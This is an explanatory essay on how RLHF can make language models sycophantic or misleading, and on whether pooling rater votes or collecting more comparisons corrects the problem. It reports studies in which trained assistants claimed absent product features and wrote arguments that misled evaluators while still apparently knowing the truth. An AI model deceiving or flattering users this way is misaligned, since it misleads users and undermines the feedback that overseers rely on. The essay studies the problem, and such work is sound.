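The experiment has a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model was trained on only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that average about 5,000. They had GPT-4o check the shortened examples, and it classified 86 to 88% as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

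Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but they supplied full passages, trained a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, and the original pattern also depended on the older model or the way it answered. They tested only this set-up and did not repeat the human evaluations.

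The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about 30% of cases and limited the length of programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The original researchers reply on the same page that cutting text is common in widely used training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

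The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training. A developer who wanted correct answers would let the model read the passage, and Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard practice. But the reply is partly persuasive on the narrower question of why errors lean the same way. A reward model without access to the passage is in much the same position as a rater who can't check a claim about keto diets. The experiment shows that training against such a reward model can produce arguments that mislead people, at least when the model being trained can't find the right answer either.

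### When the model has the answer

A capable assistant usually does have the right answer to a question that invites a misconception. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to this case. An assistant advised customers in a simulated shop, where it could see a table of product features and the customer could see only the price. In some scenarios the table showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, and in others it did not show whether the product had that feature.

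In scenarios where the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the feature was present 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. Where the table gave no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the researchers tested the models on the facts with separate multiple-choice questions, the answers suggested that the models could still largely identify the truth but had stopped reporting it.

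The feedback behind these figures came from a language model rather than people, despite the method's name. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had trained the models earlier, in *RLHS*, using Llama-3.1-70B to play the customer and judge the conversations. In the later study, a language model also classified the assistant's claims. The researchers checked an AI judge of misleading language against two groups of people, of 1,200 and 300, and it matched the human majority 70 to 90% of the time. That supports the measurement of the assistant's behaviour, but it doesn't show that human customers would have rewarded the same claims.

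A separate experiment in *RLHS* had 200 human participants shop with one of two assistants. One was trained on simulated customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and the other on their satisfaction after they found out whether the purchase met their needs. Participants rated the two almost equally at first, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned what they had bought, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Participants regretted 64% of their choices with the first assistant, compared with 23% with the second. On the study's scale, those who used the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

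So people did not notice the misleading advice until they saw its results. The shop is an extreme case because it hid the relevant facts by design. People also discover a bad purchase sooner than they discover most misconceptions. Someone who accepts a false explanation of why veins look blue may never learn that it is wrong.

### Which errors grow with difficulty

These causes make different predictions about what happens as questions get harder. A simple model helps to compare them, though nobody has fitted it to the 2023 data. Let $p$ be the probability that a rater picks the truthful answer, $a$ the strength with which raters' knowledge favours the truth, and $c$ the advantage that the false answer has in presentation. Then

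$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a-c$$

Suppose the way the false answer is written gives it a constant advantage of $c=0.6$. On an easy claim with $a=3$, this lowers accuracy only from 95% to 92%. With $a=1$ it lowers accuracy from 73% to 60%, and where raters know nothing, so that $a=0$, from 50% to 35%. The same advantage lowers accuracy more when raters know less, so a decline in accuracy on harder claims does not by itself show that raters share the misconception.

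Shared belief affects $a$. It makes errors grow with difficulty if the hard claims are falsehoods that many people believe, because $a$ then falls below zero and most raters choose the falsehood even when both answers are equally well written. If a claim is hard only because it is obscure, $a$ falls no lower than zero. Missing opinions also cause more errors on obscure questions, where more people have no opinion, but random choices can only lower accuracy to one half. A general preference for answers that agree with the user would be a constant bias and act like $c$.

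The effect of training depends on the question and on how much training there has been. More training can raise $c$ for the same claim by teaching the model to defend it more convincingly. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators judged a model's outputs for the same sample of questions from before and after training, and made more mistakes on the later outputs. If ordinary training has the same effect, rater accuracy measured on an early model's answers will overestimate accuracy on a later model's.

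## Does asking more people about each answer help?

When raters are unreliable, a developer can ask several of them about each pair of answers and keep the majority's choice. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that this helps when rater accuracy, $p$, is above one half but not when it is below.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that an odd number of raters, $n$, judge the same pair without conferring (unlike a panel that votes after a debate), and that each picks the truthful answer with probability $p$. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give the probability that the majority is right as

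$$P(n,p)=\sum_{i=\lceil n/2\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $i$ raters pick the truthful answer. With five raters and $p=0.6$, the terms for three, four and five correct votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which sum to 0.683. The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

| Rater accuracy | 1 rater | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
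| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

As the panel grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 if $p$ is above one half and falls toward 0 if $p$ is below one half.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that makes the reason clear. Add two raters to an odd panel. They can change the verdict only if it rests on a single vote. A panel that is right by one vote goes wrong if both newcomers are wrong, and a panel that is wrong by one vote comes right if both are right. For a panel of $n=2m+1$ raters, the net change is

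$$P(n+2,p)-P(n,p)=\binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Everything before the last factor is positive, so the change has the sign of $2p-1$. Shteingart and colleagues state the theorem only for raters who do better than chance, but the same equation also holds for raters who do worse.

Even when larger panels are more accurate under the theorem, a reliable verdict can require many raters. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, a developer needs 29 raters per item at $p=0.65$, about 270 at $p=0.55$ and about 6,800 at $p=0.51$.

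Adding raters may also leave each one less time. Arrhenius and Markström consider a fixed total of time, with accuracy that starts at 50% and rises at a constant rate as a person studies the question. If one rater with all the time would reach 80% accuracy, three raters with a third of the time each would reach 60%, and their majority vote would reach 65%. In this model, three people do better than one only if working as a group makes each of them learn more than twice as fast. Real learning is less regular, but the example shows that a larger panel isn't necessarily the best use of a fixed amount of time.

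The unfavourable half of the theorem also shows up in practice. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century artworks and recorded whether each estimate was above or below 30,000 dollars. For a work worth 100,000 dollars, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Prelec and colleagues explain that the professionals all assumed expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared assumption once for every person who holds it.

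On the hardest misconceptions in the 2023 sycophancy experiment, the effect of larger panels depends on how the errors were spread over the claims. If $p$ were 0.65 on every claim, a majority of five would be right about 76% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always. With the uneven split described earlier ($p=0.25$ on 10 of the 33 claims and 0.82 on the rest), a panel of either size would be right about 70% of the time. Pooling five votes helps in both cases, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth from the earlier draft's report that pooling improved the feedback.

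### Easy and hard items together

Raters judge most items in a real collection of comparisons well, but not all of them. In this made-up example, 80 of 100 items are easy, with $p=0.75$, and 20 are hard, with $p=0.4$. The table shows the percentage of items on which the majority is right.

| Raters per item | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 40 | 68 |
| 5 | 90 | 32 | 78 |
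| 19 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 101 | almost 100 | 2 | 80 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Going from one rater to five raises overall accuracy by 10 points but lowers accuracy on the hard items by 8. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the larger panel had worked. With very large panels, overall accuracy settles at 80%. All the remaining errors are on the hard items, where nearly every panel would return the same wrong verdict.

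About 40% of raters still pick the truthful answer on each hard item, however many the developer asks. Majority voting discards this split and makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer, whereas keeping the separate votes leaves the error as it was. If the developer trains on every vote separately, the best-fitting gap on the hard items (the truthful answer's score minus the wrong answer's) is $\log(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.41. If the developer trains only on the verdicts of panels of five, the truthful answer wins 32% of the time and the gap widens to about −0.77. With panels of 101, it is nearly −4. These figures treat the hard items as alike, so that the reward model fits one gap to all of them.

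The table also shows that overall accuracy peaks at about 83% with 19 raters, then falls toward its eventual limit. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, found this pattern using simulations and mathematical analysis. Moderate-sized groups do best on average when easy tasks outnumber hard ones and accuracy is further above chance on the easy tasks than it is below chance on the hard ones. Both conditions hold in the example.

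The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, explains that a moderate-sized group is a noisy sample of the population, so it can be right by chance when most of the population is wrong. This is a reason not to pay for enormous panels, but it does little to correct misconceptions, because nobody can identify the roughly four of 20 hard items that the panel of 19 gets right by luck.

### Votes that share their errors

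Condorcet's theorem also assumes that votes are independent. If two raters tend to make the same mistakes, the second vote adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure this with an effective number of votes.

The average of $K$ independent votes has variance $p(1-p)/K$. If every pair of votes has correlation $c$, *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the variance becomes

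$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}$$

Matching the two expressions gives the number of independent votes that would be equally noisy:

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)c}$$

As $K$ grows, this number approaches $1/c$ but never exceeds it. If the correlation is 0.2, even a million votes are worth no more than five independent ones.

The mixed example shows where such a correlation can come from. The raters vote independently on any single item, but items in the set differ in difficulty. If one rater got an item wrong, that item is more likely to be hard, so the next rater is more likely to have got it wrong too. The correlation is the variance of $p$ across items divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is average accuracy. In this example it is $0.0196/0.2176$, or about 0.09, so a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 11 independent votes.

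Recent measurements of this effect come from AI systems acting as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten judges on 1,133 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones.

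These figures don't transfer directly to people, who differ from each other in other ways than language models do, but the formula applies to both. The figures should worry a developer who plans to replace a panel of people with a panel of models.

Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and $K$ independent advisers are each right with probability $p$. If they all agree, they are right with probability $1/(1+(q/p)^K)$, where $q=1-p$. For five raters with $p=0.65$ on every item, that is 96%. On the uneven set of 33 claims, a unanimous panel of five is right only 78% of the time, because most of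 its unanimous mistakes come from the 10 bad claims.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula for the effective number describes the averaging of standardised errors, not whether a majority is right. In the mixed example, putting 11 raters with an accuracy of 0.68 into Condorcet's formula gives 90%, but the true limit is 80%. The effective number measures how much an average vote would vary, so a panel can have a high effective number and still be consistently wrong about veins.

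Arrhenius and Markström note that correlation between raters' mistakes can be useful when it is negative. Raters who make mistakes on different items correct each other, so a developer might recruit people who learned their science from different sources. This would help with a mistake that appears in one country's schoolbooks, but not with one that appears in every country's.

### Giving better raters more weight

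So far every vote has counted equally, but it makes sense to give more weight to raters who know more. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for this in 1979. It estimates how reliable each rater is from the votes alone, without any known answers. It needs several votes on each item and a record of who cast them.

Take comparisons in which either answer could be the truthful one. The procedure is as follows.

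1. Take the majority's choice as a first guess at the truthful answer for each item.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing that person's votes with the current guesses.
3. Make new guesses, giving more weight to raters with higher estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses and the estimates stop changing.

The full method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses, and gives each rater a table of error rates (a confusion matrix) instead of a single accuracy. If an independent rater has accuracy $a$, the best weight for their vote is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 0.6 gets 0.41, so one rater at 0.9 can outvote five at 0.6. A rater at 0.5 gets zero weight, and a rater below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

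Weighting votes this way can correct some items that a simple majority gets wrong. In the earlier example about veins, 20 raters in 100 know the physiology, and the truthful answer loses by 44 votes to 56. Suppose those 20 are also better on other subjects, with an overall accuracy of 0.9 against 0.7 for everyone else. The weighted vote then favours the truthful answer by about 64 to 47. If their overall accuracy is only 0.8, the weighted vote is almost a tie. If they know physiology but are no better than the others on other subjects, all 100 raters get the same weight and the false answer still wins, because the method identifies people who are reliable in general, not those who happen to know the one fact that may be needed to reject a misconception.

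Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy cannot detect when the majority shares the same mistake. Suppose three raters judge 20 pairs. Two of them grew up with the same misconceptions and always pick the sycophantic answer, while the third always picks the truthful one. The procedure starts by treating the majority's choices as correct, so it estimates the raters' accuracies at 100%, 100% and 0%. Weighting their votes by these estimates produces the same answers, so the procedure stops.

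More computation wouldn't help, because the votes fit two opposite explanations equally well. Either the first two raters are always right and the third is always wrong, or the reverse. Any set of two-way votes has this symmetry, because if we switch which answer is truthful on every item and replace each rater's accuracy $a$ with $1-a$, every vote is exactly as probable as before. Starting from the majority selects one explanation, but the votes contain no evidence for that choice.

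An expert can break the symmetry by settling some of the 20 pairs, which will show the developer that the two agreeing raters got them wrong. These known answers have to come from hard items, because raters who do well on screening questions about vaccines may still be wrong about veins, and a high score on the easy questions would give their mistakes more weight. In the mixed example, each rater has the same overall accuracy of 0.68, so the method weights them equally and does no better than a majority vote.

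### Learning from the votes without pooling them first

Another approach is to skip the verdict and train a model on the separate votes while estimating how reliable each rater is. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for tasks with a fixed set of labels. Their method treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

$$P(\text{label } y)=\beta_i\,P_\theta(y)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

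Here $P_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$, $K$ is the number of possible labels, and $\beta_i$ is rater $i$'s reliability, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together. When a rater's labels seldom fit what the model learns from the other raters, that rater's $\beta_i$ falls and their labels have less influence.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on four collections of human labels. From each, they used only the raters who agreed most and least with the known answers, which made the rater pools unusually mixed. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the smaller of two models. "Separate labels" means ordinary training on every label, ignoring who gave it.

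| Task | Majority vote | Separate labels | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 66.6 | 70.8 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Personal attacks | 84.9 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Film reviews | 86.7 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 61.6 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

On toxic comments, taking a majority vote was worse than not pooling the labels at all. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute this to unreliable raters who dominated the vote. On personal attacks, the two approaches did about equally well. On the emotions task, where trained raters of similar quality had supplied the labels, no method had a real advantage. The emotions result may be the most relevant to misconceptions, because if all the raters have picked up the same false belief from diet books, there are few differences in reliability for a pooling method to use.

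One of their simulations comes closer to the problem of a wrong majority. They used PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, and simulated three raters who each labelled every question. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two were right only 10% of the time. Training on the majority vote gave 39.3% accuracy and training on Dawid–Skene's labels gave 35.1%, but REALM reached 64.8%, close to the 67.7% from training on the true answers.

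The votes alone can't explain this, since the wrong raters outnumbered the right one. A likely explanation, which the paper does not give, is that the language model had already learned some everyday physics, so its early predictions matched the right rater's labels best. The model's knowledge would then have served in place of the known answers. That is encouraging for mistakes that only people make, but much less so for misconceptions that a model has also learned from human writing.

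The result also depended heavily on how quickly the reliabilities adjusted. In a version with one label per question, accuracy was about 66% when they adjusted quickly and about 40% when they adjusted slowly. A developer without any known answers could not tell which setting had worked. Ghiasvand and colleagues also list as a limitation that the method gives each rater a single reliability for all questions in a task, though a person may be good at some kinds of question and bad at others. The method produces labels, so it would need changes before it could train an assistant that writes free-form answers.

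### Reversing raters who are consistently wrong

A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided the developer knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build this idea into the reward model. They give each rater $k$ a number $\alpha_k$, and model the probability that the rater prefers option $i$ to option $j$ as

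$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R_i-R_j)\big)$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the reward model's scores. A positive $\alpha_k$ means that the rater's choices count as given, a value near zero means that they count for little, and a negative value means that training reverses them. Raters don't need to judge the same pairs.

The method has the same symmetry as Dawid–Skene. Reversing every score and the sign of every $\alpha_k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a reward model that prefers good behaviour and one that prefers bad behaviour fit the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues start with all scores at zero and every rater weighted equally, so that the majority sets the direction.

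In simulations with ten raters, this approach picked the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered consistently wrong ones. With one reliable rater and three consistently wrong ones, it picked the right direction in none of 200 runs. When the scores started from large random values instead, it was right in 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one consistently wrong one, and in 62.5% of runs with one reliable rater and three consistently wrong ones. The votes alone cannot determine which direction is right, so the result depends on the starting scores.

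When most raters were reliable, the method worked well on simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and a quarter of the raters always preferred the worse attempt. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time with the new method and roughly half as often with the best alternative tested. Hosseini and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons and concluded that "feedback quantity cannot substitute for feedback quality".

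All of these raters were simulated, and the tasks did not involve language. Real raters are also rarely wrong about everything, which is a bigger problem for catching misconceptions. Someone who is right about vaccines and wrong about veins has a good overall record, so the method would give their choices positive weight on both. Hosseini and colleagues found that simulated raters who reversed their choices only some of the time got a low weight instead of a negative one. They leave for future work weights that vary with the situation and the use of outside evidence to set the direction. A developer who knew which items most raters get wrong could reverse the majority's choice on those items, but finding them takes the same outside evidence.

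### Asking what other people will say

Prelec and colleagues ask each rater to answer the question and to predict how other people will answer it. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to an interview with McCoy reported by RetailWire, only about a third of a group of MIT students correctly answered "no", but the predicted share was 23%. The rule picks "no" because it was more common than predicted, even though most of the students answered "yes".

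Suppose that 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were not, and 90% would say so if it were. People know these tendencies but don't know which case is true, so on average they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes. This is lower than predicted, which makes "no" surprisingly popular. A majority vote would return "yes" in both cases.

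Asking people how confident they are does not achieve the same thing. On the Philadelphia question, the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also constructed two questions with the same votes and confidence but different correct answers. On both, confidence was two-thirds among those who said yes and five-sixths among those who said no, so no formula based only on votes and confidence could get both right.

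They tested the rule on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where people had also given their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. On state capitals, it made 48% fewer errors.

On general knowledge questions, the reduction was only 14%. This was the only study to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so its participants were perhaps the closest to a typical pool of raters. For 81% of its items, people predicted a split between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. When predictions are near 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is usually the same as the popular one.

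The rule seems well suited to the example about veins. The 20 raters who know the physiology probably also know that most people learned the diagram with blue veins, so they would expect to be outnumbered. The rest would expect most people to agree with them. If raters predicted, on average, that 30% would pick the truthful answer, the actual 44% would be higher than predicted, and the rule would select that answer even though most raters chose the other one. The rule needs only an informed minority, whereas Condorcet's theorem needs an average accuracy above one half.

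The rule can pick the wrong answer on easy items. If 95% of raters choose the truthful answer but they predicted that 97% would, the falsehood is surprisingly popular. A developer would want to test for this before using the rule on a whole collection of comparisons.

The rule needs an informed minority to correct the majority. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on what respondents know, and that the answer best supported by incomplete or misleading evidence may be wrong. Their respondents answered short questions or looked at pictures, and nobody was trying to mislead them, whereas raters in the sycophancy experiment read a paragraph written to deceive. If that paragraph persuades even the raters who half-remembered the truth, the correct answer loses the unexpected votes that the rule relies on.

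## Does collecting more comparisons for training help?

A developer with money for more judgements can spend it on new pairs of answers instead of asking more people about the old ones. New pairs can cover more subjects, and a reward model trained on comparisons about medicine and law will score answers on those subjects better than one trained only on comparisons about cookery. New pairs also reduce noise, since training averages over similar comparisons even when each pair gets a single vote. Whether they remove a bias towards the false answer depends on how training turns votes into scores.

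### The Bradley–Terry model

The training formula described earlier uses the difference between two scores to estimate the log-odds of the raters' choice. It is based on the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank things by comparing them in pairs. Because only differences between scores matter, adding the same number to every score doesn't change the estimates.

The gaps also add up. If raters prefer answer A to B by 60 to 40, and B to C by 60 to 40, each gap is about 0.405. The gap between A and C is then about 0.81, so the model predicts that raters would prefer A to C 69% of the time, although nobody has compared them. A developer can learn about many answers from few comparisons this way, so new pairs are worth collecting as long as the votes are sound.

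### What unlimited data would do

As shown earlier, the best-fitting gap in scores between two answers is the log-odds of the vote. If a share $q$ of all raters would pick the sycophantic answer over the truthful one, then as a flexible enough reward model gets more data, the sycophantic answer's score minus the truthful one's converges to $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, whatever the raters' reasons.

If raters pick the sycophantic answer 55% of the time, the gap converges to $\ln(0.55/0.45)=0.20$ in its favour. The table shows how precisely a given number of comparisons measures this preference.

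| Comparisons | Standard error of the 55% (points) | Standard error of the gap | Chance that most votes go to the truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.06 | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | practically zero |

With 100 comparisons, the developer has about a one-in-eight chance of getting a reward model that favours the truth by luck. With 10,000, that chance is effectively zero. Collecting more comparisons leaves the gap at about 0.20, whereas training on the majority verdicts of larger and larger panels would widen it.

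By the same arithmetic, if 55% of raters pick the truthful answer, the chance of learning the wrong order is 13% with 100 comparisons and almost zero with 10,000. The 2023 experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that most raters pick the truthful answer more often than not, even on hard misconceptions. More comparisons therefore help on items where most raters are right but do harm where most are wrong.

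Raters seldom judge one pair 100 times, but the figures apply to any group of comparisons that the reward model treats alike, and it may treat hard claims much like easy ones. From thousands of votes about vaccines and the climate, it might learn that raters prefer corrections in general, and then score a correction about veins highly too. This is the best reason to expect more comparisons to help with misconceptions, though experiments are needed to show how far such learning carries over.

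### How a small gap becomes a habit

A gap of 0.20 sounds harmless, but as shown earlier, training to the exact optimum of score minus penalty can turn a narrow majority among raters into a near-uniform habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia of Harvard and Boston University, gives a general rule for that optimum. Write $s$ for the strength of optimisation, which is the reciprocal of the penalty weight $\beta$ described earlier, so that a weak penalty means strong optimisation. The trained assistant then gives each answer the probability

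$$\pi_s(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{s\,r(x,y)}\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over its answers. Each answer's probability grows or shrinks according to its weight $e^{sr}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer is sycophantic and 0 if it is not. The share of sycophantic answers is $\mathbb{E}_0[g]$ before training and $\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{sr}]/Z$ afterwards. Subtracting the first from the second gives the paper's central result:

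$$\text{change in sycophancy}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,\;e^{s\,r}\big)}{Z}$$

Training therefore increases sycophancy if and only if the starting model's sycophantic answers have a larger average weight than its other answers. Because $g$ takes only two values, the covariance simplifies and the change is $p_1p_0(m_1-m_0)/Z$, where $p_1$ is the starting share of sycophantic answers, $p_0=1-p_1$, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of sycophantic and other answers.

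Suppose that, for the raters who lean 55 to 45, every sycophantic answer scores exactly 0.20 higher than every truthful one, and that 30% of the starting model's answers are sycophantic. At an optimisation strength of 10 (a penalty weight of 0.1), each sycophantic answer has about 7.4 times the weight of a truthful one, and the share of sycophantic answers rises to about 76%.

More comparisons make this outcome more predictable but not better. With 100 comparisons, the estimated gap could easily fall one standard error to either side of 0.20, putting the final share anywhere from 30% to 96%. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to 72% to 80%.

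The starting model's share of sycophantic answers also matters. If it were only 1%, the same gap and strength would raise it to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that training has little sycophancy to amplify if the starting model is very likely to answer correctly whatever the user believes.

A small majority for the truth has an equally large effect in the other direction. If raters pick the truthful answer 65% of the time, roughly the average that Sharma and colleagues found on their hardest misconceptions, the same training would reduce the share of sycophantic answers from 30% to about 0.1%. Raters with that accuracy are therefore good enough in this idealised setting. The remaining concerns are the items on which most raters are wrong, and differences between answers of the same kind, which the example leaves out.

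### When scores vary within each kind of answer

Under weak optimisation, $e^{sr}$ is close to $1+sr$, so the change in sycophancy is approximately $s\,p_1p_0$ times the difference between the average scores of the two kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. Weak optimisation therefore increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers score higher on average.

Under strong optimisation, a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can outweigh the average. Suppose every truthful answer scores 1, while nine in ten sycophantic answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually convincing one, scores 5. Truthful answers then have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If 30% of answers are sycophantic at the start, training at a strength of 0.1 lowers that share to 29%, but training at a strength of 1 raises it to 71%, because nearly all the added weight goes to the convincing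 falsehoods. The paper proves the point with the roles reversed, using rare but excellent truthful answers. A developer who compares average scores can therefore miss the problem, and raters who reject ordinary falsehoods give little protection if they accept the most convincing ones.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule with a different weight. If $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the change in sycophancy is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,U^{N-1})$. This formula depends only on the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.002 has the same effect as one of 0.20. Even a tiny lean can therefore decide the outcome once there are enough comparisons to measure it reliably.

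### Which comparisons set the gap

Many comparisons in a real collection reveal nothing directly about sycophancy. Two answers that both correct the user may differ in clarity, and two that both agree may differ in warmth. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap between agreement and correction comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They define a bias statistic by taking the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, and averaging them over the mixed pairs the starting model would produce:

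$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ is the probability that raters prefer $y_1$, an agreeing answer, to $y_0$, a correcting one. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, then with unlimited data the mean reward gap equals $B$. Light training then increases sycophancy if $B$ is positive and reduces it if $B$ is negative.

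$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement more often than not. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and win 60% of their comparisons against corrections, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1%. Raters then prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are $+0.41$ for a plausible answer and $-4.60$ for an absurd one, and their weighted average is about $-0.09$. The absurd answers lose so heavily that they pull the average score of agreeing answers below that of corrections. The paper proves that this can happen with any majority for agreement short of 100%.

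That should give a developer little reassurance, because the average determines the result only when training is very light. At a strength of 10, the absurd answers in this example almost disappear, the plausible ones become more common, and sycophancy rises from 30% to about 96%. A developer could also misread a larger collection, because adding comparisons with obviously foolish agreeing answers would lower the average score for agreement without changing any votes on the plausible falsehoods.

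Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and even unlimited data does not fix a bad fit. In one of the paper's constructed cases, with four possible answers, $B$ is $+0.32$, yet the best-fitting scores give agreeing answers a slightly lower average. The paper's guarantee that the mean gap will favour agreement applies only when $B$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted preferences and every probability lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. This is demanding for raters who lean only 55 to 45. With probabilities anywhere from 10% to 90%, the reward model's predictions would have to be within about 1.8 percentage points on average. For small leans, the theory therefore describes a tendency under a good fit more than a guarantee.

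Shapira and colleagues suggest that $B$ may be positive because raters favour answers that feel supportive or spare the user's feelings, or because they share the user's belief. If shared belief matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on these judgments produces more sycophantic assistants than training on judgments from independent raters.

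It would be useful to test whether raters independent of the user give better feedback, but nobody has reported doing so. Independent raters would help with mistakes that only the user makes, such as misremembering a date. They would help less with common misconceptions, since they may have learned from the same school diagram as the user.

### Tests on public reward models

The theory assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons, so a shortage of data can't be the cause of the sycophancy it predicts. But the theory doesn't show what happens with finite data, or how a large network generalises from one claim to another.

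Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. In the comparison described earlier, the agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of prompts, and the larger models did no better than the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong one.

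They then split the prompts by the direction of this tilt and used best-of-$N$ on answers from a different model. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on prompts tilted towards correction, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The same reward model both measured the tilt and picked the answers, so the best-of-N result is not very surprising. It mainly shows that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The 30 to 40% figure is rough, partly because the agreeing and correcting answers were written under different instructions. The researchers acknowledge that reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their more encouraging style. Some prompts also contained no mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour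 and guesses blue.

More importantly, the tests involved no raters. They started from finished reward models, so they show how a tilt in those models affects behaviour, but not that raters' mistakes caused the tilt. The reward models also scored correction higher on most prompts, about 60 to 70%.

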